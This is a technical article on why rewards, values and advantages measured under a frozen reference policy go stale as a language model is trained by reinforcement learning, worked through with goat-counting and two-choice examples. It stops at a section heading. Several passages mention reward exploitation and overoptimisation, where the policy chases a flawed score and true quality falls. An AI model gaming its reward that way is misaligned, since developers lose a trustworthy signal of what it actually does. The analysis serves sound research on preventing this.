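# Rewards Estimated from a Frozen Reference Policy, and How They Go Stale as the Trained Policy Changes

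## What is frozen, what moves, and which rewards depend on it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it late in training to turn a model that can continue any text into one that gives helpful answers or works through problems correctly. Every output needs a score, but a training run produces far more outputs than people could read, so developers often estimate the scores. They collect judgments or measurements on the outputs of an early version of the model, build an automatic scorer from them, and keep using that scorer as training changes the model.

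A reward estimated from a frozen reference policy can become wrong as the trained policy changes, even if no one alters the estimate. Whether it does depends on what the developers measured and how they used the reference policy to measure it.

### The terms, on one maths problem

Suppose a model is asked how many goats are on a farm that keeps only hens and goats, with 30 heads and 84 legs in all. The answer is 12. The model writes its solution one step at a time. It can start with a guess (15 of each makes 90 legs, which is too many) and adjust, or it can write down two equations and solve them.

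A *policy* is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. In *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the *state* is the problem plus the steps so far, the *action* is the next step, and the *reward* is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The *value* of a state, $V$, is the expected final reward if a specified policy continues from there, which in this case is the chance of ending at 12. $Q$ is the same chance after a particular next step is added. The *advantage* of a step, $A = Q - V$, is how much the step raises or lowers the chance of success.

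Value, $Q$ and advantage are all defined for a particular policy, which is easy to forget when the notation omits the policy. Suppose the early model is bad at algebra, and opens by guessing half the time and by writing equations the other half. It reaches 12 in 70% of attempts after guessing but only 10% after writing equations, so its value at the start of the problem is 0.40. Training on other problems then makes it good at algebra. It still uses each opening half the time, but its success rate is now 75% after guessing and 95% after writing equations, so its value is 0.85.

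| Opening step | $Q$, early policy | Advantage, early policy | $Q$, later policy | Advantage, later policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and adjust | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| Write equations | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.95 | +0.10 |

The answer key stays the same throughout, but a developer who recorded the advantages early and kept using them would push the later model away from its better opening.

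Most current methods are *policy-gradient* methods. For each step the model took, the trainer works out which change to the model's parameters would make that step likelier, and moves in that direction by an amount proportional to a score. The score can be the reward, the advantage, or the reward minus a *baseline*, a number that the trainer subtracts to reduce noise. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, explains, a baseline $b(s)$ that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged:

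$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]=0 .$$

Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ from the score doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible steps sum to one, so a push of equal strength on every step cancels out. This is true for any number $b(s)$, including one measured long ago under another policy. An outdated baseline therefore makes updates noisier but doesn't turn them the wrong way on average. An outdated advantage can do so when it is used as the score itself.

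The last term is *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

If the trained model opens with equations 90% of the time and the early model did so 50% of the time, the divergence for that choice is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Lambert writes that, in practice, trainers sample text from the current policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities on it. In this direction, the divergence grows large when the trained policy puts weight on text that the early model would hardly ever have produced.

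### The standard pipeline

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases, and most later work does the same.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model changes as it learns to imitate a fixed set of good answers. When this stage ends, the developers save a copy of the model as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the standard recipe, this copy never changes.

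In the second phase the policy stands still and the reward model changes. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers to many prompts, and people mark which answer in each pair they prefer. The developers then fit a *reward model* $r_\phi$, often another copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number, to predict those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

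$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

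A pair of answers adds 0.13 to the loss when the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores it two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

Where the pairs come from matters more for drift. The loss averages over answers that the fine-tuned model wrote, so it doesn't test the reward model on other kinds of answer. For example, a third way to solve the farm problem is to count two legs for each of the 30 animals, which makes 60, and then assign the remaining 24 legs to 12 goats, at two extra legs each. If the fine-tuned model never wrote a solution like this, there are no labels for it, and the reward model's score is a guess based on the solution's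 resemblance to other text.

The third phase is the reinforcement learning itself. The trained policy $\pi_\theta$ starts as one more copy of the fine-tuned model and changes so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. One purpose of the penalty, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. The need for it comes from the reward model standing still while the policy moves. Up to five models, or versions of a model, take part in this phase:

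| Part | What it does | In the third phase |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | Learns to write better answers | Changes at every update |
| Sampling copy | Writes the current batch of answers | Refreshed from the trained policy every few updates |
| Value network (some methods only) | Predicts value, for use as a baseline | Trained continually to follow the policy |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Frozen |
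| Reference policy | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen |

The sampling copy and the reference policy are both past versions of the trained policy, but papers that mention an "old policy" usually mean the sampling copy. Lambert says trainers commonly make one to four updates per batch before replacing the sampling copy, so it is rarely far behind the trained policy. The reference policy may be thousands of updates behind by the end of a run.

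Current practice departs from the standard recipe in several ways. Some developers alternate between refitting the reward model on the policy's new outputs and updating the policy, a setup that *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) studies. Where a program can check the answer, as in the goat example, it replaces the reward model. The program scores "12" the same whichever policy wrote it, so drift cannot make that reward stale. Many recipes of this sort have also dropped the KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* (2026) gives the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples, the latter trained with no reference policy. But even a run with a perfect checker may use baselines, values or step-by-step rewards estimated from an earlier policy, and those need separate treatment.

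### Three signals tied to the reference policy

**A reward model fitted to the reference policy's outputs** uses that policy as a source of examples. The developers want to estimate what people would prefer, which doesn't depend on any policy and so doesn't change as the trained policy drifts. But the estimate can become less accurate, because the trained policy starts to produce text unlike the text in the labelled pairs. In principle, a reward model that had learned people's preferences perfectly would stay accurate however far the policy drifted.

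Many developers do not fit the reward model to their own starting policy. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, scores its policy's outputs with a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and collects no new human labels. The reward model's training data can then differ from the policy's outputs even before the first update. *Rufus-Air* reports a related problem with prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset, whose instructions were broader and more complex. The reward model had trouble scoring the policy's answers to them consistently. *Rufus-Air* trained its released model on a different set of prompts.

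**Values and advantages from the reference policy's continuations.** To score a step in the farm problem without human labels, a developer can stop the solution after that step, have some policy finish it many times, and count how often it reaches 12. This estimates $Q$ for the policy that finished the solution, which Setlur and colleagues call the *prover policy*. With enough continuations, the estimate can be as accurate as needed, and it stays accurate for the prover even as the trained policy changes. In the table of openings above, −0.30 is still the correct advantage of writing equations under the early policy, but it is no longer the advantage under the policy in training.

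A frozen score of this kind evaluates a hybrid of the updated and starting policies. *Critical-State RL* (2026), a study of models that make a series of calls to outside tools, considers training a model's behaviour at one selected call against action values measured under the starting policy. The resulting objective equals the expected reward of using the updated policy at that call and the starting policy at all the others. In the farm problem, the current model would write the opening and the early model would write the rest. The hybrid's results match the real policy's at the start of training, but they can diverge once updates also change the model's behaviour at other steps.

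Estimating rewards from a policy other than the one being trained is not always an error. Setlur and colleagues deliberately use a different policy, which they call the prover, and find that even a prover weaker than the trained policy can help it improve. A very strong prover can be useless, because it recovers from any step and so gives good and bad steps nearly the same score. For a step reward, then, the prover's distance from the current policy matters less than whether its successes and failures still distinguish the steps the current policy should keep from those it should drop.

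**Quantities computed from the reference policy's probabilities.** The KL penalty is the plainest case. The trainer recomputes it on the current policy's own text, using the reference policy's probabilities as a fixed point of comparison, and apart from sampling noise it is exactly what it claims to be at any amount of drift. Whether staying close to that point is still a good idea is another matter. *Controllable AI* (2026) puts the limitation plainly: the penalty restrains drift and does not repair a stale or exploitable reward. ("Stale" there refers to people's preferences changing over time, which is a problem separate from policy drift.)

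*Log-ratio rewards* come from the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues start from its known solution, in which the best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the total is one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every Bradley-Terry comparison. A language model trained on preferences therefore already contains a reward model, given by the ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's. This ratio can also score parts of an answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) derives scores for individual steps from a model trained only on whether final answers are right, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes the version for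 single tokens, the word fragments that language models write. If the trained model gives the equation-writing step a probability of 0.9 and the reference policy gives it 0.5, the step's reward is $\beta\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about $0.59\beta$.

A log-ratio reward can go stale even though its formula stays correct. The model in the numerator was trained on a particular set of outputs, and if it stays frozen while the policy changes, it may become unreliable on the policy's new outputs, as any fitted reward model can. PRIME keeps retraining this model on the policy's current outputs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this keeps the model calibrated and reduces exploitation of the reward.

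The *optimal regularised value* is less obvious. It is the best score that any policy could achieve on a prompt under the KL-penalised objective, with the penalty already subtracted. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, make use of the fact that it can be written entirely in terms of the reference policy:

$$V^*(x)=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\right].$$

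With the early model's 40% success rate on the farm problem and $\beta=0.5$, $V^*$ is about 0.63, well above the early model's own value of 0.40. The formula doesn't include the current policy, so a developer can estimate $V^*$ once, before training, and drift will not make it stale. The value of the *current* policy, as Brantley and colleagues point out, needs new estimates throughout the run. Both numbers may come from the same batch of answers by the frozen model, but the 0.40 can go stale as an estimate of the current policy's value once training changes that policy.

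The reference policy also doesn't have to be the starting policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) applies the same formula but uses the sampling copy as the reference and refreshes that copy at a fixed interval. How long a quantity stays frozen is a design choice, and it can be a few dozen updates or a whole run.

### Stale rewards and stale samples

In this literature, "staleness" refers to two faults. A stale reward is a score that is wrong for the current policy, even though that policy just wrote the output, as when the reward model wrongly scores the new argument about the 24 leftover legs. The other fault is a stale sample, which is scored correctly but came from an older policy. For example, the checker may correctly mark a guess-and-adjust solution that the model wrote five updates ago. The batch then contains more guessing than the current policy would produce,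 so an update that treats the batch as current will be somewhat inaccurate.

Samples go stale mainly because many systems are asynchronous. To save time, some machines generate answers while others update the policy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Long answers accumulate more of the first kind, so discarding the stalest samples tends to discard the harder problems.

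A small lag may do little harm. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, reports that 58.9% of up-to-date samples were correct, against 55.6% of samples one update behind. The gap disappeared when problems of equal difficulty were compared. The stale answers were longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens against 1,015, because answers to hard problems take longer to write and are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. These results measure sample quality at a lag of one update, so they don't show how much worse learning gets at longer lags.

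Trainers can correct for stale samples by capping the lag between the policy that wrote them and the current policy, or by applying importance weights, which count an output more heavily if the current policy is more likely to write it than the earlier one was. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a recipe that avoids the mismatch by making one update per fresh batch and then discarding the batch. Every importance weight is then exactly 1, which the developers confirmed in their logs. They still list error in the reward as a separate danger that fresh samples don't address, since partial-credit and step-level scores can pull the policy toward the score and away from the task.

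*Rufus-Air* uses a training recipe in which a frozen reward model scores the policy's own new outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes how the reward model's errors can grow as the policy changes, making the scores unreliable. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a similar account of reward models trained on fixed data. Overoptimisation is the later stage, when the estimated reward still rises but the true reward falls.

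Repairing a stale reward means changing the scorer, because correcting only the policy update reweights the samples without fixing their scores. The direct way is to collect judgments on the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model on them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead refit it on the old judgments, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. They apply the same kind of probability ratio that corrects stale samples to the reward model's loss, in addition to any correction in the policy update.

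The term "on-policy" can hide which fault a run has. Strictly, it means that the current policy produced the data. *Definitions & Background*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, notes that in work on preference training, people also use it for data from the same version of the model before preference training began, which is the reference policy. To update a value measured by continuation, the current policy has to finish the partial solutions again, because neither fresh answers nor fresh human preferences will update it.

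## What theory says about values measured under an old policy

When a trainer measures a value by letting the reference policy finish the task, that value stays correct for the reference policy. How useful it remains for the trained policy depends on how far that policy has moved from the reference and where in the update the trainer uses the value. A problem with two choices is enough to show the main results.

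The model first picks method A or method B. Method A succeeds 60% of the time, whichever policy carries it out. Method B requires a second choice and succeeds only if the model gets that choice right. The reference policy picks A and B equally often, and after picking B it gets the second choice right 20% of the time. Training later raises that 20% to 95%, perhaps because other problems exercise the same skill.

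The reference policy's value at the start is 0.40, halfway between 0.60 and 0.20, so its advantages are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. For the trained policy, B is the better method, succeeding 95% of the time, compared with 60% for A. B overtook A when the policy's success rate at the second choice passed 60%, but the stored numbers did not change.

### Why old advantages justify a small step

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that people now call the performance difference lemma. It expresses the gap between two policies using the advantages of only one of them. Course notes titled *Performance Difference Lemma* give the form that suits a task with a fixed number of steps $H$:

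$$V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\text{ref}}(s_0)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_h,a_h\sim\pi}\left[A^{\text{ref}}(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

We can see why the result holds by recording the reference policy's value at every state the new policy visits. The first value is the reference policy's starting value and the last is the final reward, so the changes from one value to the next add up to the final reward minus the starting value. Each change is, on average, the reference advantage of the step taken.

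A policy that always picks B and then chooses correctly 95% of the time has a reference advantage of −0.2 on its first step. At the second choice the reference value is 0.2, so the right option has an advantage of +0.8 and the wrong one −0.2. This policy's average advantage there is 0.75. The two steps sum to 0.55, which equals the rise in value from 0.40 under the reference policy to 0.95 under this one.

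So the old advantages give the right answer at any distance, as long as the trainer averages them over the states that the *new* policy visits. A trainer working from old data has the states that the old policy visited. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". The usual way around it is a *surrogate*, an approximate objective that scores the new policy's choices but keeps the old policy's states. For a policy that picks B with probability $p$ and then chooses correctly with probability $q$, the two gains over the reference policy are

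$$\text{surrogate: } (0.2-0.4p)+0.5\,(q-0.2),\qquad \text{true: } (0.2-0.4p)+p\,(q-0.2).$$

They differ by $(p-0.5)(q-0.2)$, the change in the first choice multiplied by the change in the second. This difference is very small when both changes are small, but may not be when both are large.

| Policy | Success predicted by the surrogate | True success |
|---|---|---|
| $p=0.55$, $q=0.25$ | 0.405 | 0.4075 |
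| Always A, $q=0.95$ | 0.975 | 0.60 |
| Always B, $q=0.95$ | 0.575 | 0.95 |

The prediction is nearly right after the small move. After the large moves, it ranks the two policies in the wrong order because it credits the always-A policy for doing well at a choice that this policy never faces.

Kakade and Langford turn this into a guarantee for a cautious update, in which the new policy follows a target policy $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old policy otherwise. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the average old-policy advantage of the target's choices at states that the old policy visits, and let $m$ be the largest such average, in size, at any single state. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which counts a reward $t$ steps away at $\gamma^t$ of its face value, the improvement is at least

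$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The gain is proportional to $\alpha$, while the penalty is roughly proportional to $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small, so a small enough step always helps if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive. In the two-choice problem, suppose the target policy always picks A and always gets the second choice right. Moving 10% of the way to it raises success by 0.056, while the old advantages predict 0.060. Moving all the way raises success by 0.20, while they predict 0.60.

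The theorem's guarantee covers only tiny steps. Kakade and Langford recommend $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$, where $R$ is the largest reward per step. With $\gamma=0.98$, $R=1$ and $\mathbb{A}=0.1$, the policy would follow the target in one choice out of 2,000. Their algorithm measures the advantages again under the updated policy before each new step, so many small steps can add up to a large change. A trainer who takes the same small steps but keeps the first set of advantages loses the guarantee after the first step. In the two-choice problem, that trainer will keep pushing towards A long after a fresh measurement would favour B.

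Language models make the problem harder because their answers are long. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the exact correction multiplies each token's term by a further factor, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's for everything after that token. The surrogate sets this factor to one. The original error bounds also contain $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is infinite when the task is undiscounted, as it usually is for language models, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives new bounds for answers of finite length.

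A finite bound can still be too loose to be useful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the classical bounds grow with the square of the answer's length, so the bound for an answer ten times as long is a hundred times as loose. Their tighter bounds depend on the largest divergence at any single token. The usual safeguard, clipping each token's probability ratio separately, cannot control that divergence, so they discard whole answers that exceed a limit. These results cover the short lag between the trained policy and the copy that generates its answers. A frozen reference policy is much further from the trained policy, and the bounds are not useful at that distance.

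### How far drift can move a value

Surrogate bounds concern the whole policy's performance, but a trainer with a stored value for one state or step needs to know how wrong that value could have become. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for agents that search for and read documents. The method returns to a decision, tries an alternative action, and uses a frozen copy of the policy to finish both the original and the alternative run.

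Their bound measures drift by *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities. If one policy picks the right option 95% of the time and the other 20%, the total variation is 0.75. Suppose the final score lies between 0 and 1, at most $L$ decisions remain after the action, and the two policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation at every point that either could reach. Then

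$$\left|Q^{\pi}(s,a)-Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right|\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\le L\varepsilon .$$

The proof runs the two policies side by side, with their random draws matched so that they choose the same action as often as possible. They choose the same action at each decision with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and therefore at every decision with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. Their scores are the same if every action matches and differ by at most 1 otherwise.

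| Drift per decision, $\varepsilon$ | 10 decisions left | 50 decisions left | 500 decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.64 | more than 0.99 |

If two policies differ by 2% at each decision, a value measured under one can be wrong for the other by up to 0.64 over 50 decisions. The error can reach this limit in tasks where a single slip ruins the result. Suppose the reference policy slips 2% of the time at each of 50 decisions. It succeeds in 36% of attempts, so the stored value is 0.36. If training produces a policy that never slips, it succeeds every time, and this improvement leaves the stored value too low by 0.64.

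The two-choice problem also meets the bound exactly. One decision remains after B, the total variation there is 0.75, and B's success rate rises by 0.75. The bound is correct about the sign too. Under the reference policy, B's value is 0.40 below A's. A's value cannot change, so B stays behind as long as the bound is below 0.40, which covers every success rate up to 60% at the second choice. If 50 decisions followed B instead of one, the guarantee would fail once the policy drifted by about 1% per decision.

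When two actions are compared, either value can change, so Meng and colleagues double the allowance to $2\min(1,L\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $L=50$ it equals 2, the full distance from the worst possible credit to the best. In that case, we can't tell from the bound whether a step that once looked harmful is still harmful.

These are worst cases, and most drift does less damage. If the trained policy changes only its wording, total variation rises, but the chance of success may stay the same. The bound also depends on what counts as a decision. Meng and colleagues count complete actions, such as a search or a final answer, and allow at most 16 per episode, whereas a count of tokens can run to thousands. They also refresh the frozen copy after every batch, so their bound only needs to cover the drift from one update and doesn't support keeping one copy through a whole run.

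A trainer who has measured drift as KL divergence can often get a tighter bound than the table's. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.0008 at each decision therefore gives $\varepsilon\le0.02$, and the bound over 50 decisions is again 0.64. But KL divergences add up along an episode, so the trainer can sum them to 0.04 before applying the inequality. The value can then have moved by at most $\sqrt{0.04/2}$, or about 0.14. This bound grows with the square root of the number of decisions but, like the table's, assumes that the limit of 0.0008 holds at every point the policy can reach.

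### The policy that a frozen value scores exactly

A frozen value is exact for the hybrid policy described in *Critical-State RL*. In the two-choice problem, this hybrid makes the first choice as the trained policy would and the second as the reference policy would. It succeeds 20% of the time if its first choice is always B, and 60% if it is always A. The stored advantages rank these two hybrids correctly, but neither will be deployed.

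This reading separates drift that matters from drift that doesn't. Let $D_{\text{out}}$ be the KL divergence between the updated and the starting policy, summed over every decision *except* the one being trained and averaged over episodes that the updated policy produces. For rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, *Critical-State RL* shows that

$$\left|\Delta J-\Delta J_{\text{hyb}}\right|\le R_{\max}\sqrt{2D_{\text{out}}},$$

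where $\Delta J$ is the real policy's gain and $\Delta J_{\text{hyb}}$ the hybrid's. The trained decision itself doesn't enter. It can change as much as it likes, and the frozen value stays exact if the rest of the policy stands still. In the two-choice problem, a policy that always picks B has a $D_{\text{out}}$ of 1.34, all of it from the second choice. With a reward of 0 or 1, which has an effective $R_{\max}$ of one half, the bound on the gap is 0.82. The actual gap is 0.75.

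It follows that a frozen value for the last decision of an episode never goes stale, since no decisions come after it. The values for early decisions can go stale because the policy may change how it makes later ones.

Keeping the rest of the policy fixed is difficult in practice. A trainer can restrict the update to the chosen decision, but the same parameters produce all the other decisions, so those may shift too. The size of that shift can't be read from a routine training log. *Critical-State RL* points out that measuring $D_{\text{out}}$ requires complete episodes from the current policy, so a KL figure averaged over the tokens of the training answers does not measure it.

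A toy model in the same paper shows what can happen if training continues regardless. The surrogate rises from 0 to 0.847 by step 10 and 0.969 by step 60, while the true return peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. The decline comes from a built-in penalty that grows steadily with the distance travelled, so the model illustrates the pattern but is not evidence for it. The paper also reports a run on Nemotron-Super-120B, a large Nvidia model, in which the score on a public tool-use benchmark peaked at step 15 while validation on the training domain kept improving until step 35. Those two scores come from different tasks, and the run did not measure $D_{\text{out}}$, so ordinary overfitting to the training domain could explain the result equally well.

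### A stale baseline adds noise

The harm also depends on how the trainer uses the estimate. An outdated baseline adds noise to the updates without biasing their average, and the two-choice problem shows how much noise.

Suppose the trained policy still picks A and B equally often, but now chooses correctly after B 95% of the time. Its true value at the start is 0.775, and the trainer subtracts the reference policy's 0.40 as a baseline. Measured on the log-odds of picking B, the average update is +0.0875 whichever number the trainer subtracts, so learning heads towards B as it should. Only the scatter between samples changes:

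| Baseline | Average update towards B | Variance of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Current value, 0.775 | +0.0875 | 0.036 |
| Stale value, 0.40 | +0.0875 | 0.071 |
| None | +0.0875 | 0.186 |

The stale baseline doubles the variance, so the trainer needs about twice as many samples for the same precision. It is still much better than no baseline.

The protection is lost if the baseline depends on the action. Meng and colleagues prove that such a baseline adds a bias, and they give an example with two actions, worth 0 and 1, where the bias cancels the whole signal. If the baseline returns the value of whichever action the model took, subtracting it from that action's value always gives zero, so the model learns nothing even though each value is accurate.

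A developer can break the condition by accident when using a value network. Many algorithms subtract the value of the state before a step and add the value of the state after it as an estimate of the reward still to come. The second value depends on the action. With frozen values, the score for picking B becomes 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.2, the same as the stale advantage. A developer who means to use an old value network only as a baseline should check that its output for the next state never enters the score.

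### A stale potential cancels out

Trainers often want to reward progress before the final answer arrives, a practice called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The trainer assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, and pays the model for the change in potential at each step:

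$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Lecture notes on *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues also showed a partial converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best.

The bonus is safe because its terms cancel. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this for an episode that ends. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so without discounting, the total is the original reward plus the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total is the original reward minus a constant.

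Now let the potential be the reference policy's stale value, which is 0.40 at the start, 0.60 after A, 0.20 after B and zero at the end.

| Path | Bonus for the first choice | Bonus at the end | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | +0.2 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A, failure | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| B, right second choice | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B, wrong second choice | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

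Method A gets a larger bonus than B at first but loses it at the end, so every success is worth 0.6 and every failure −0.4, whichever method the model used. The trained policy therefore averages 0.20 with A and 0.55 with B, which preserves the true gap of 0.35.

A potential is in effect a baseline spread over successive steps, because the bonuses from any state onwards add up to minus that state's potential, which the next action cannot affect. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, states the matching result for the best policy, whose action values all shift by $-\Phi(s)$. Wiewiora (2003) proves that, for algorithms that learn a table of action values, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as starting the table at that potential. For these algorithms, a stale potential is therefore a poor initial estimate that later experience overwrites.

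Shaping can change which ending the learner prefers if the potential of the final state is not set to zero. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. Unless the trainer sets both potentials to zero, the learner prefers the ending with no reward for any discount factor above about 0.1. A value network normally gives finished answers a nonzero potential. If its output is always exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, keeping that potential only doubles the reward. If the network scores some finished answers wrongly, its errors become part of the reward the policy is trained to maximise, and the policy can then drift towards answers that the network overrates.

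Recent papers appear to disagree about whether the potential has to stay fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026), which predicts how much text a model has left to write, warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. The difference is in whether the terms cancel, which they do when the number added on entering a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it. A trainer who scores each complete episode with a single version of the potential meets that requirement, even if the next batch uses a new version. Freezing a stored value for the whole run makes it go stale, but also makes it safe to use as a potential, because it then meets the requirement automatically.

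The theorem guarantees that adding a potential-based reward doesn't change which policy is best, but a misleading potential can still slow the search for it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, notes that earlier reports of faster learning came mostly from grid worlds and other small problems, and that most successes in robotics used simpler bonuses without this guarantee.

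### Stale credit for a single step can mislead

The bonuses cancel only if each choice is credited with all the bonuses that follow it. Some methods credit a step with only its own bonus. In the two-choice problem, later bonuses then don't offset A's +0.2.

Setlur and colleagues train process advantage verifiers to supply step rewards of this kind, and add them to the current policy's own chance of success. The effective reward for a step is

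$$Q^{\text{current}}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\text{ref}}(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the weight of the step reward and the reference policy plays the part of the prover. For the trained policy, B scores $0.95-0.2\alpha$ and A scores $0.60+0.2\alpha$. B wins only if $\alpha$ is below 0.875. At a weight of 0.5 it wins by 0.85 to 0.70, and at a weight of 1 it loses by 0.75 to 0.80. A trainer who used the frozen advantages alone, with no term for current success, would push towards A however good the policy became at B.

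The current $Q$ in this formula limits the error, and estimating it requires fresh outcomes from the current policy. The analysis by Setlur and colleagues also requires that the prover's advantages not be too strongly opposed to the policy's own. Here they are opposed at both actions, with −0.2 against +0.175 for B and +0.2 against −0.175 for A. Drift alone doesn't cause this opposition. If the second choice had improved from 20% to only 50%, the stored advantages would be too large but would still favour the right method.

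The same arithmetic applies to other formulas that reward one step at a time. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, scores each step by the final outcome plus a weighted change in potential across that step, with no sum over later steps. It also varies the discount to penalise long-winded reasoning, and proves that correct solutions still receive more total reward than incorrect ones. That result compares whole solutions and gives no guarantee for individual steps. If the potential came from a frozen policy and the discount were 1, B would again need a weight below 0.875. *TACO* borrows the form of the potential bonus but normalises rewards across a group of answers, so it uses the theorem to argue that its design is sound, without claiming the full guarantee.

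Stale credit does more harm than the single comparison suggests, because it also delays the point at which the reward favours B. Let $q$ be the policy's current success rate at the second choice. B earns the higher effective reward only when $q$ exceeds $0.6+0.4\alpha$, so at a weight of 0.5 the policy has to reach 80%, when 60% should be enough. Until then the reward pushes the policy towards A, and a policy that seldom picks B gets little practice at the second choice. Kakade and Langford found that this kind of trap can arise even with accurate values. In their two-state example, learning in the first state cut visits to the second from 20% of the time to as little as one in ten million, and progress stalled for a long time. A stale step reward adds a push in the same direction, and in the two-choice problem a weight of 1 or more makes the trap permanent, because $q$ can never exceed the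 threshold.

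## An optimal value that can be computed from the reference policy

The optimal regularised value $V^*$ is the best score that any policy can reach once the KL penalty is subtracted. A developer can estimate it from the reference policy's answers alone, and unlike a value measured under an old policy, it doesn't go stale as the trained policy changes.

### Deriving the value

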